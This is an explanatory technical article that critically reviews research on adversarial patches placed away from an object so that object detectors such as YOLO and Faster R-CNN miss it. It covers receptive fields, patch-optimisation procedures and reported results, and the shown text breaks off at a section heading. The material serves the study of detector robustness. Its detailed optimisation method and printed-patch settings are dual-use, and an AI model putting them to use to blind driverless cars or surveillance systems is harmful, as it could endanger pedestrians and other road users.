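# Hiding objects from detectors with adversarial patches that do not touch them

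## What does it mean to hide an object with a patch that does not touch it?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "car". Driverless cars, drones and surveillance systems use detectors to find objects. An adversarial patch is a confined area of the image whose pixels an attacker has chosen so that a neural network makes mistakes. It is often a printed sheet placed in the camera's view. Attackers usually put the patch on the thing they want to hide. For example, someone holds a printed square against their chest, and the detector stops drawing a box around them.

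An off-object patch makes a detector miss objects that the patch does not overlap. It might sit in a corner of the image, for example. Several groups reported such patches in 2018 and 2019. To judge their results, one needs to know what a detector computes, how researchers score it, and how an attacker creates the patch.

### What a detector outputs

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define a detector's output as a set of triples $(b_i, c_i, s_i)$, where $b_i$ gives the position, width and height of a box, $c_i$ is a class from a fixed list, and $s_i$ is a confidence score between 0 and 1. The number of triples varies with the image. An image classifier, by contrast, gives one label to the whole image.

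Many patch attacks target the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, which produce all their boxes in a single pass through the network. YOLO divides the image into a grid, and each cell proposes several boxes. In YOLOv2, a cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels and proposes five boxes, so a 416 × 416 image yields 845 candidates regardless of its content. For each candidate, the network predicts an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains an object, and a probability for each class, assuming there is an object. The final score is the product of the two, so an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.8 give 0.72. An attacker can try to hide a person by lowering either factor.

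Nearly all of the candidates are useless, and the detector discards those that score below a confidence threshold. Whether a patch hides an object can depend on this threshold. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) lists three settings for the YOLOv3 detector: 0.001 for benchmark scores, 0.1 for validation and 0.5 by default for live video. If a patch lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.3, the pedestrian is a missed detection at the live video setting, meaning a real object for which the detector outputs no correct box above the threshold. At the benchmark setting, the detector still outputs the box.

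Several surviving boxes often surround the same object, and a step called non-maximum suppression deletes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, removes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next-highest box that remains. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), most detectors built on convolutional networks still need this step, but YOLO26 skips it by default because it is trained to output one box per object. A hiding patch lowers scores before this step, so there is little reason to expect that skipping it would protect a detector.

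### How researchers score detectors

A detected box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the true box exceeds some value, commonly 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If a street holds ten pedestrians and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, so researchers summarise the trade-off with average precision (AP), which averages precision over the different levels of recall. mAP is the mean AP over all classes.

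These scores can mislead about whether objects are hidden in two ways. First, mAP depends on the confidence threshold below which boxes are discarded. Lee and Kolter's YOLOv3, with no attack, scored 55.4% at a threshold of 0.001 and 40.9% at 0.5, because the higher threshold discards correct boxes with modest confidence. Second, AP can fall while every object is still detected. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) points out that a patch that triggers many false boxes also lowers the score. Recall at a realistic threshold measures hiding more directly.

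### How an attacker computes a patch

The first adversarial patches attacked classifiers. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a printable pattern that caused a classifier to ignore the rest of the scene and report a class the attacker chose, such as the well-known "toaster". A classifier gives one answer per image, so one very salient pattern can determine that answer. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried the classifier patch on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The patch failed, which they attributed to the roughly 20,000 regions the network considers. Because a detector makes a decision about each of many regions, a patch against it has to disrupt many decisions at once.

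Lee and Kolter write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D},\ t\sim \mathcal{T}}\big[J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),y)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $x$ is an image from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is the list of its true boxes. The function $A$ pastes the patch into the image after a random transformation $t$, which sets the patch's position, size, tilt and brightness. The loss $J$ measures how far the output of the detector $h_\theta$ on the patched image is from $y$. The attacker keeps the detector's weights $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the patch to increase the loss, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

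In practice this is a loop. The attacker draws an image and a transformation, pastes the patch in, runs the detector, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each patch pixel, that is, which way the pixel would have to change for the loss to rise. Every pixel then moves a small step $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J)\big)$$

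The clipping keeps each colour value between 0 and 1, because otherwise the loop can settle on values that no printer or screen could produce. Lee and Kolter ran 300,000 iterations from each of five random starting points and kept the best patch. They varied the patch's side between 80 and 120 pixels in a 416-pixel image, rotated it by up to 10 degrees in the image plane, and scaled its brightness by 0.4 to 1.6. Averaging over such changes is called expectation over transformation, and it gives a printed patch some chance of still working when a real camera captures it.

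An attack that uses the gradient is called white-box, because only someone who has the network's weights can compute it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit images and look at the outputs, and must estimate from them which changes help. The comparison table in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists a 2023 black-box patch that used up to 110,000 queries. An attacker can also compute a patch on one network and hope that it works on another. White-box results are best read as an upper bound on what a patch can do, and Woo and Lee (2026) treat their own results this way in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*.

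Because the expectation in the formula runs over many images, its solution is a universal patch, a single fixed pattern that should also work on images outside the collection. A per-image patch is optimised separately for each photograph. Saha and colleagues made both kinds, spending up to 250 iterations on each image for the per-image version. A per-image patch can show that some pattern in the corner would hide a given train or aeroplane, but it is of little use on a street, where the attacker would have to know the exact camera frame before printing it.

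### The usual case: a patch on a person

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) gives the standard example of a patch that touches the object it hides. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had concentrated on stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, build and pose, so Thys and colleagues needed a patch that would work on people it had never been placed on.

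They ran YOLOv2 over pedestrian photographs from the Inria dataset and pasted the current patch into every "person" box the detector produced, always at the same position relative to the box, with random rotation, scaling, noise and brightness changes. They then minimised a sum of three terms. One penalises colours a common printer cannot reproduce, and another penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The third term hides people, and they tried three versions of it: the highest objectness score in the image, the "person" class score, and the product of the two.

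At a confidence threshold of 0.4, a patch optimised to lower objectness alone cut recall to 26.46%. Lowering the product of objectness and class score cut it to 39.31%, and lowering the class score alone cut it only to 77.58%. The detector's own boxes on the clean photographs served as the ground truth, so the baseline is 100% by construction and recall is the share of the original detections that remain. A square of random noise in the same place cut recall to 87.14%, so covering part of a person with clutter accounts for about 13 points of the objectness patch's effect, and the optimisation for about 60 more.

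A print of about 40 × 40 cm also worked "quite well" in front of a real camera, though Thys and colleagues give no count for those trials. Most failures in the test images occurred when the patch was off the centre of the body, and the patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Researchers have since commonly kept the assumption that the patch is placed on the target. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how patches perform as the camera moves around a scene, still models an attacker who optimises a patch once and attaches it to the object.

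Unlike a patch on the object, an off-object patch covers none of the object's pixels, so everything a person would use to recognise the object is still visible. The noise control also gives a different result. When Saha and colleagues put plain white and random-noise squares in the corner of their images, accuracy did not drop. Any effect an optimised corner patch has on a distant object does not come from covering it.

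### Beside the object or far from it

"Not touching" still takes in very different situations. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, a paper on provable defences, sort patch positions into three classes:

- An over-patch has at least one pixel inside the object's bounding box.
- A far-patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image, measured along its height and width.
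- A close-patch is anything in between.

In a 416-pixel image, the 10% margin is about 42 pixels. An over-patch is defined by the object's box, not its outline, so a patch on the bare wall between a person's arm and the edge of their box counts as "over" even though it does not touch the person. The 10% margin is a convention that makes results comparable but has no special meaning inside the network.

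Published experiments often do not follow these distinctions. Saha and colleagues fixed a 100 × 100 pixel patch near the top-left corner and kept only images in which no object of the target class overlapped it. This excludes over-patches but mixes close and far ones. Lee and Kolter pasted the patch at random positions in their main test with valid colours, so it must have landed on an object in some images.

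Woo and Lee laid three printed strips, each about 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, around a parked car and viewed it from above. These strips belong in a different category from a poster in the corner of a photograph, although neither touches the car. A detector uses the pixels just outside a car to decide where the car ends, so it is unsurprising that altering them does damage, whereas pixels on the far side of the image have no such role. Someone using strips must also prepare the ground around each car they want to hide, and the protection ends when the car drives off, while one poster might affect every object in the camera's view. Even the ranking of placements is unstable. Woo and Lee's strips beat a patch on the car's roof in edited images, but the roof patch did better when they printed and filmed both. A combined total of "off-object" successes would not describe any of these cases accurately.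 The share of objects that a defence can guarantee to detect also differs between classes of placement.

### What the evidence has to settle

Saha and colleagues propose that the corner patch works by exploiting a detector's reliance on spatial context, the image content outside an object's own box. Modern detectors can use this context because they process the whole image at once, and it generally makes them more accurate. If the explanation is right, off-object patches are evidence that detectors have learned to find a pedestrian partly from the surrounding pavement and cars. But a corner patch might also work on a network that had learned nothing useful about how scenes fit together. The receptive field of an output, the part of the image that can influence it, is often the entire picture, so a strong enough signal in one corner might disturb the computation everywhere. The success of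 a corner patch is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires looking at which objects disappear, at what distance from the patch, and whether detectors that depend less on context resist better.

An attacker could use an off-object patch to hide other people without their knowledge, whereas people who carry a patch can hide only themselves. Lee and Kolter imagine a sign on the pavement that makes a driverless car's vision system miss pedestrians, other cars and street signs all at once. Saha and colleagues suggest putting a patch on a wall, a bumper or a hacked billboard. For these to be real dangers, a universal patch would have to still work when printed, work on a network whose weights the attacker does not have, and push the detector's confidence in objects below the threshold the vehicle uses, from wherever the attacker can put it.

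## How can pixels in one corner change a decision made in another?

A patch in one corner can lower the score of a pedestrian in the opposite corner only if some step in the detector combines information from both places. Convolution layers combine neighbouring pixels, and a deep stack of them can carry an effect a long way. Many detectors also rank their candidate boxes and keep only the best, so a box in one place can push out a box in another. Some newer detectors also contain attention layers, which connect distant positions directly.

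### How far convolution can reach

A convolutional network computes its output in layers. Each number in a layer depends on a small window of the layer before, usually 3 × 3 positions. After two such layers a number depends on a 5 × 5 area of the image, and after three on a 7 × 7 area. Some layers also have a stride, meaning that the window moves two positions at a time instead of one. This halves the width of the resulting map, so one step on the map now corresponds to two pixels of the image, and every later window covers twice as much ground. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, turn this into a formula for the width of the receptive field:

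$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. Each layer adds its window width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers.

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is a good worked example because *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) builds one version of its detector on it. The detector slides one more 3 × 3 layer over the feature map from VGG-16's last convolution to score the regions that might hold objects.

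| Layers | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 3 × 3 convolutions | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Pooling (2 × 2, stride 2) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Two 3 × 3 convolutions | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Three 3 × 3 convolutions | 4 | 24 | 40 |
| Pooling | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| Three 3 × 3 convolutions | 8 | 48 | 92 |
| Pooling | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| Three 3 × 3 convolutions | 16 | 96 | 196 |
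| Region proposal layer (3 × 3) | 16 | 32 | 228 |

The total matches the 228 pixels that Ren and colleagues report. Araujo and colleagues list 212 pixels for VGG-16 because they include a final pooling layer, which adds 16 pixels but is not part of the detector, and exclude the proposal layer.

Ren and colleagues enlarge each image until its shorter side is 600 pixels, and treat 1000 × 600 as typical. A 228-pixel receptive field extends 114 pixels in each direction from its centre. Suppose a patch fills a 40-pixel square in the top-left corner of the enlarged image. It can affect the scores only of proposals centred within 154 pixels of both the top and left edges, an area covering about 4% of the image. The second stage of the detector classifies each proposed region from a rectangle of the same feature map, and the values at the edge of that rectangle depend on pixels up to 98 pixels outside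 it. A pedestrian on the far side of the image is out of range in both stages, so if a corner patch hid that pedestrian from this detector, convolution could not be the reason.

Deeper networks have much larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues give 1,027 pixels for ResNet-101, another common base for detectors. A single stage of 23 blocks adds 736 of those pixels, because each block contains one 3 × 3 convolution at an accumulated stride of 16, which adds 32 pixels. ResNet-50 has only six blocks in that stage, and its receptive field is 483 pixels.

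An output's receptive field can be wider than the image and still not cover all of it. A field of 1,027 pixels extends 513 pixels each way, so in a 1000 × 600 image an output at the right-hand edge cannot depend on the leftmost 480 pixels or so. Saha and colleagues, who tested their corner patch on YOLOv2, write that its final outputs have receptive fields spanning the whole image, which is nearly right. The formula gives 566 pixels for YOLOv2's standard layout, or 283 each way, in an image 416 pixels wide. The receptive fields of the grid cells in the last row and last column therefore stop just short of the patch in the top-left corner, but the other 144 of the 169 cells can depend on it.

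These figures suggest testing the same corner patch on Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 and with ResNet-101, to separate the effect of convolution from that of the other routes. *DPatch* gives the clean accuracy of both versions, but its tables of attack results cover only ResNet-101, whose convolutions reach farther across the image.

### Influence fades well before the edge of the field

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that most pixels in a receptive field have very little influence on the output. They measured a pixel's influence by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field.

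Influence falls off toward the edge of the receptive field because fewer paths connect the outer pixels to the output. In a stack of ten 3 × 3 layers with stride 1 and equal weights, the receptive field is 21 pixels wide. Along a single row of pixels, there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 paths from the output back to the image, since each layer offers a choice of three positions. Only one path ends at the leftmost pixel, while 8,953 end at the centre pixel, and each pixel's influence is proportional to its number of paths.

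A path's final position is a sum of many small independent steps, so by the central limit theorem the influence approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as layers accumulate. For $n$ layers with windows of width $k$ and equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With ten 3 × 3 layers, the standard deviation is about 2.6 pixels, so most of the influence comes from the middle 11 of the 21 pixels in the theoretical field. With forty layers, the theoretical field grows to 81 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles, to about 5.2. Adding layers therefore widens the effective field but makes it a smaller share of the theoretical one.

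Luo and colleagues extend the argument to random weights and, with further assumptions, to the ReLU nonlinearity that many networks use. They also measured trained networks, including a ResNet that labelled every pixel of street scenes and had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. Its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training. After training the diameter was about 150 pixels, so the effective field covered roughly 7% of the theoretical area.

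If detectors behave the same way, a corner patch should mostly affect nearby objects, and its effect should fall steeply with distance. This prediction is weaker than the hard limit set by the receptive field, because the derivative describes small changes to ordinary images, whereas an attacker can change thousands of pixels by any amount and search for the values that best exploit a weak connection. Training also widened the effective field by half in the street-scene network, so a detector may have a wider field if distant content was useful during its training. The prediction is easy to test by plotting missed detections against distance from the patch.

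### Competing for a limited number of places

Faster R-CNN classifies only some of the roughly 20,000 regions it considers. These start as reference boxes, nine at each position on a grid. Non-maximum suppression at an IoU of 0.7 cuts them to about 2,000, and at test time Ren and colleagues pass at most the 300 highest-scoring boxes to the second stage. An object with no box among the 300 cannot appear in the output, however clearly visible it is in the image.

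A patch could exploit this without changing the pedestrian's score. If it triggered 300 boxes around itself that scored higher than the pedestrian's box, the pedestrian would drop to 301st place. The patch's distance from the pedestrian would not matter, because the ranking covers the whole image.

Ren and colleagues measured how much the detector depends on this ranking, for a different purpose. They removed the scores and gave the second stage a random sample of boxes. mAP fell from 55.1% to 44.6% with 100 boxes and from 56.8% to 51.4% with 300, and it barely changed with 1,000. So the ranking matters more when the list is short. A patch that filled the list with its own boxes would do more harm than random sampling, which still picks boxes from all over the image.

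Filling the list is hard because suppression deletes boxes that overlap too much. With VGG-16, a 40-pixel corner patch can affect the scores of about 900 reference boxes, but many of those overlap heavily, so 300 may not remain after suppression. With ResNet-101, the patch can affect boxes farther away, which gives the attacker many more to work with.

Many detectors also cap their final output, commonly at 100 boxes per image, the limit used in the main score of the COCO benchmark, a large set of everyday photographs. To push out a pedestrian scored at 0.9, a patch would have to create a hundred false boxes with higher scores. This would be a strange way to hide someone, because anyone monitoring the system would see a hundred objects that are not there. Crowding out is more plausible for objects that the detector already scores low. YOLO detectors have no proposal stage, so a patch could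 crowd out their real detections only at a final cap.

Non-maximum suppression also lets one box remove another, but only if they overlap enough. Saha and colleagues ran YOLOv2 with a suppression threshold of 0.45, and two boxes on opposite sides of an image have an IoU of zero. Even a false box covering an entire 416 × 416 image has an IoU of only about 2% with a pedestrian's box of 40 × 100 pixels. To remove the pedestrian's box, a false box has to lie almost on top of it and score higher, and a patch that can produce such a box can already change scores at the pedestrian's position.

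Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, describe a possible exception. Suppose the detector stops reporting object A because something partly covers it. Box B, which A's box used to suppress, now survives and may suppress box C. In a dense crowd, a chain like this could carry a change some distance. But each link requires two heavily overlapping boxes, so the chain cannot cross an empty stretch of road.

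The closest thing to direct evidence for crowding comes from *DPatch*. Liu and colleagues counted where the detector's regions of interest fell. These are the candidate regions it treats as likely to hold objects. They clustered in the top-left corner when the patch was there and spread over the whole image when there was no patch. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack works mainly because the patch, rather than the normal objects, occupies these regions.

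Their counts fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one in which the patch lowers real objects' scores by changing the features. Liu and colleagues trained the patch with a loss that treated it as the only object in the image. That loss favors a patch that attracts boxes, and it equally favors one that makes everything else look like background. The regions also gathered at the patch in YOLO, which has no shortlist of proposals to fill. Measuring the real objects' scores before the ranking step would distinguish the two explanations, because crowding leaves those scores unchanged.

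### Attention, and detectors that crop first

An attention layer recomputes the features at each position as a weighted sum of the features at every position, so a pixel can affect any output, however far away. *Cost-Efficient Multi-Scale Fovea for Semantic-Based Visual Search Attention* (2026) contrasts YOLO's mainly local processing with DETR, a transformer detector that models relations between objects across an entire scene. Huang, Wang and colleagues have studied attacks on detectors that use a related component, the non-local block.

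R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, blocks nearly all of these routes. It warps each proposed region to 227 × 227 pixels and extracts features from those pixels alone, so pixels outside the region don't affect its score (*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, 2013). The proposals come from selective search, a hand-designed procedure that merges similar neighbouring groups of pixels, so there is no learned proposal score for a patch to inflate. Saha and colleagues point out that this design makes R-CNN much slower and less accurate than detectors that process the image once.

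Fast R-CNN, which came between the two, also crops, but it crops the feature map after the convolutions have run. *Cascade Region Proposal and Global Context for Deep Object Detection* (2017) notes that such a crop already contains some information from outside the region. It also adds features pooled over the whole image, because the surroundings may help to identify an object. With these global features, a corner patch could affect a distant box even if the receptive field were small.

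Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) compared the three designs in a small controlled test in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*. Each image had a pullover or a shirt in its top-left quadrant and other items in the remaining three, and the network had to tell pullovers from shirts. In one version of the data, pullovers always appeared with a dress, a coat and a bag, and shirts always appeared with trousers, a sandal and an ankle boot. They then swapped the two sets of surrounding items at test time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

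| Rest of the image | Crops the image (as in R-CNN) | Crops the feature map (as in Faster R-CNN) | No crop (as in YOLO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random other items | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Usual companions, 75% of the time | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Usual companions, always | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Companions swapped at test | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

In the last row, the pullover or shirt was fully visible in every image, and the network without a crop misclassified them all. The test is extreme, because the companions predicted the answer perfectly during training and the networks had only two convolution layers. The middle column is striking because features at the edge of a crop in such a shallow network should depend on only a narrow strip outside it, yet that strip was enough to outweigh the object.

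Kayhan and van Gemert also tested full detectors on COCO photographs. They blacked out everything around an object, then restored the surroundings a little at a time. R-CNN did not depend on the surroundings. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 classified best with 100 pixels visible on each side of the object, at 90.2% and 87% accuracy, and did worse as more was restored. This is consistent with an effective receptive field that favours nearby pixels. In the reverse test, YOLOv3 was 4.7 points more accurate with the object blacked out and its surroundings visible than with the object visible on a black background. The black rectangle still showed the object's size and position, which may explain part of the result.

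### What happens when nobody is attacking

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether an ordinary object can disturb detections elsewhere in the image. They cut an object out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another and slid it across the picture, running a detector at each position. In their main example, they moved an elephant across a living room and used a Faster R-CNN variant, the most accurate of their five detectors. At some positions the detector stopped detecting a cup or a book, and at one it relabelled a chair as a couch.

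To measure how common this was, they took 29 images and moved the pasted object in steps of 5 pixels. They matched the boxes before and after pasting and averaged the overlaps, with a lost box scored as zero. A position counted as "affected" if this average fell below a threshold.

| Positions counted | Affected, threshold 0.5 | Affected, threshold 0.95 | Affected, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
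| All positions | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers no detected object | 4.5% | 9% | 22.4% |

The bottom row is the relevant one for off-object patches. The 4.5% figure misses cases where one of four objects vanishes and the others stay put, because the average is then 0.75. At the 0.99 threshold, a box whose edges shift by a pixel or two can count as affected, and changed labels and new false boxes also lower the average. The share of positions with a lost object is therefore at most 22.4%, and could be much lower. Effects at a distance do occur without optimisation, but they are the exception. Similarly, in Saha and colleagues' controls, an unoptimised out-of-context patch in the corner lowered mAP only from 76.04% to 75.93%.

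Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is "feature interference", in which features from outside an object mix into the features that decide its label. In their example, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box left the label unchanged, but also blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box corrected it to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". This is only one image, but it shows that pixels outside a box can change the label of what is inside it, even when they contain no meaningful scene.

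The researchers also copied objects within the same photograph and still saw detections change, so unfamiliar combinations of objects cannot be the whole explanation. The abrupt edges of a pasted cut-out remain a possible cause, because the training images contain nothing like them.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, took the opposite approach and removed objects. They erased one object at a time and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background. They tested image classifiers and segmentation networks, which label every pixel, but not detectors. Their classifier test compares two edited versions of a photograph, one with the target erased, say a keyboard, and one with the keyboard intact but something near it erased. A sound classifier should score "keyboard" higher in the second. In 34% of cases, at least one image that still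 contained the target scored lower than the image without it. For computer mice the figure was above 90%, although the mouse classifier had an average precision of 0.88, so a good benchmark score did not rule out heavy dependence on the surroundings.

In the segmentation network, erasing a car noticeably changed the labelling of the road in 21% of images and of the pavement in 22%. Unedited photographs showed the same pattern. The network's overlap with the true pavement area was 0.67 in images with cars and 0.40 in those without, though the two groups of scenes may differ in other ways. Shetty and colleagues found that most removals had little effect, while a few specific pairings, such as plants and pots, had a large one. Damage from the editing itself would have been spread more evenly. The interference that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe does not depend on such pairings. A corner patch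 might therefore exploit associations the network has learned between particular objects, as in Shetty's experiment, or a general leakage of features across the image, as in Rosenfeld's.

*ContextShift* (2026) tests detectors on COCO images, changing either the object within its original scene or the scene around it. For natural backgrounds, it scores how well an object fits a scene by how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. It reports a consistent suppression effect across these changes, and finds that adding shifted contexts to the training images improved performance across the board. Shetty and colleagues found something similar with their own networks. After they trained on images with objects removed, the share of images in which erasing an object disturbed the segmentation of the road fell from 21% to 9%.

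## Did the first corner patches hide objects or only lower the score?

The claim that a patch can hide objects it does not touch began with *DPatch*, which Liu and colleagues published in 2018, and a stronger attack that Lee and Kolter published in response in 2019. Lee and Kolter also printed their patch and showed it to a webcam. Both teams measured success by the drop in the detector's mAP, which fell almost to zero in some tests. But false boxes also lower mAP, so low scores alone do not show that either patch hid anything.

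### Making the patch the only object in the picture

Liu and colleagues paste a small square of random pixels into a photograph. They replace the photograph's list of true objects with a single box that exactly covers the patch, labelled with a class they have chosen, such as "tv". They then change the patch's pixels to lower the detector's ordinary training loss against this false list. The loss is smallest when the detector reports a television at the patch and nothing else. They call this the targeted attack. In the untargeted version, the box gets the label 0 instead of a class.

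The default patch is 40 × 40 pixels and sits in the top-left corner. The test photographs come from Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 object classes.

| mAP (%) | Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 70.01 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted patch | 2.90 | printed as 0.00, but the class scores average 3.4 |
| Targeted patch | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Patch made on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |

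The 0.98% mAP comes from a "tv" patch only 20 pixels wide, after 200,000 training iterations. In the four example photographs for this patch, the detector outputs only a "tv" box on the patch, with a probability of at least 0.997. The choice of class affected mAP much more than the patch's size did. A "boat" patch left 33.50% after the same amount of training, while "cow" patches 20, 40 and 80 pixels wide left 0.38%, 0.36% and 0.29%.

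The text and tables of *DPatch* disagree in several places. The text gives an untargeted result of 0 for Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, but the table covers the ResNet-101 version and shows 2.90%. The abstract puts both detectors below 1%, but neither patch made on YOLO brought YOLO that low. The targeted row for Faster R-CNN averages 1.44%, not the printed 0.98%, mainly because it lists 9.09% for sofas where the training log has 0.00%. These discrepancies do not change the overall result, since every overall figure is below 4%.

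Strangely, the patch made on Faster R-CNN hurt YOLO more than YOLO's own patches did, although a patch usually works worse on a network it was not made for. Position also seemed not to matter. With a "bike" patch, mAP was about 25% whether the patch stayed in the corner or moved to a random place in each image, even though mAP could have fallen further. If a patch's influence fades with distance, random placement should work better, because it puts the patch closer to the objects on average and sometimes on top of one.

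### Pixel values that no image can contain

Lee and Kolter found that Liu and colleagues never clipped the patch's pixels to the valid colour range of 0 to 1, which may explain both oddities. Without clipping, an optimiser can set a pixel to 40 or −15, values that an ordinary image file cannot store. A convolution multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the results, so a pixel with the value 40 contributes forty times as much to the next layer as the brightest pixel a camera can record. A signal that strong might disrupt almost any convolutional network from almost any position.

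They repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with photographs from COCO, with and without the limit, and compared it with their own attack, which later work such as *PatchZero* (2023) calls Robust DPatch. The table gives mAP in per cent at their three confidence thresholds.

| Test | Threshold | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pixel values, fixed in the corner | 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 0.25 |
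| | 0.1 | 50.3 | 7.23 | 0.1 |
| | 0.5 | 40.9 | 4.88 | 0.05 |
| Valid colours, random positions | 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| | 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| | 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

Lee and Kolter conclude that their patch takes YOLOv3 from 55.4% to single digits, but with valid colours the only single-digit score is 7.2%, at a threshold of 0.5, where the detector scores 40.9% without a patch. Compared at the same threshold, the falls are still large, from 55.4% to 13.8% and from 40.9% to 7.2%.

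The two halves of the table differ in more than whether the patch's colours were valid. The patch with unlimited pixel values was always 120 × 120 pixels, upright and in the top-left corner, while the patch with valid colours varied in size, tilt, brightness and position. So some of DPatch's weakness in the lower half, where it left 39.6% instead of 9.21%, may come from the harder conditions.

### Why the two losses behave differently

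DPatch lowers the loss for a false list of objects that contains only the patch, while Lee and Kolter raise the loss for the true list. The DPatch paper's formula for its untargeted attack also raises the loss for the true boxes and labels, but the training procedure it describes uses the patch's box instead.

Lee and Kolter suspect that the false list fails because of how YOLO ties objects to grid cells. The patch's box belongs to one cell, and the loss depends mostly on the candidate box responsible for that cell, so the loss is already low once the detector recognises the patch. Continuing to report the pedestrians and cars may add a small objectness penalty, but it adds none for their box positions or labels. The optimisation can therefore settle on a patch that the detector recognises confidently alongside everything else, and they often saw this happen. With the true list, every cell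 that a real object overlaps contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector finds none of the objects. The gradient therefore keeps pushing the patch to suppress objects all over the image.

The results with valid colours support Lee and Kolter's choice of loss. The detector scored 13.8% with their patch and 39.6% with DPatch. Both patches went through the same random positions, sizes and tilts, so they covered objects about equally often, and covering objects cannot explain the gap of almost 26 points.

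Some of the rest of the drop probably came from the patch covering objects, since it took up between 4% and 8% of the image and sometimes landed on one. Lee and Kolter remark that DPatch with valid colours did only slightly better than a random image. If so, pasting any picture of that size at a random place lowers the detector's score by up to about 15 points, and their own result of 13.8% includes that loss.

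The objects the detector still found also matter for the claim about driverless cars. Lee and Kolter's abstract describes a patch that makes the detector miss every object in the image. With valid colours, the detector still found cars best at the 0.001 threshold, with an AP of 34.69%, and people best at the 0.5 threshold, with an AP of 23.06%.

### The printed patch

For the physical test, Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam in natural light, with YOLOv3 running live. In their published frames, boxes around people and objects disappear when the patch is in view, even if the people or objects are moving, as long as the patch is steady. They don't report the number of trials or a success rate.

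The patch had less influence on objects farther away. At the side of the frame, it had to be larger to suppress distant objects, and it could not suppress those that the detector was confident about. This fits the prediction from effective receptive fields that a patch's influence fades with distance, but it does not fit the equal results for corner and random positions in *DPatch*, which used pixels of unlimited strength.

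A small student project at Swarthmore College gives similar evidence. In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020) tried to build a patch for YOLOv3 that would hide a person from anywhere in the image, inspired by Lee and Kolter's result. They found that the detector's average confidence in the person was 0.801 higher with the patch along the edge of the image than with the patch in the interior, which means that the edge positions barely worked. They therefore restricted the patch to within 25 pixels of the person during training.

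With that restriction, a 100 × 100 pixel patch lowered the average confidence on the test images from 0.978 to 0.297, just under the 0.3 threshold for a failed detection. A noise square of the same size left it at 0.989. But the test set had only three images, so the average can mislead. It would also be 0.297 if two of the people had vanished completely and the third had kept a confidence of 0.89.

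They blame the edge failures on YOLO's grid, arguing that a patch must share a cell with the person to affect the person's detection. This can't be right in general, because each cell's output depends on pixels far outside the cell. A simpler explanation is that a patch in valid colours has less effect on detections farther away.

### Halving AP without hiding anything

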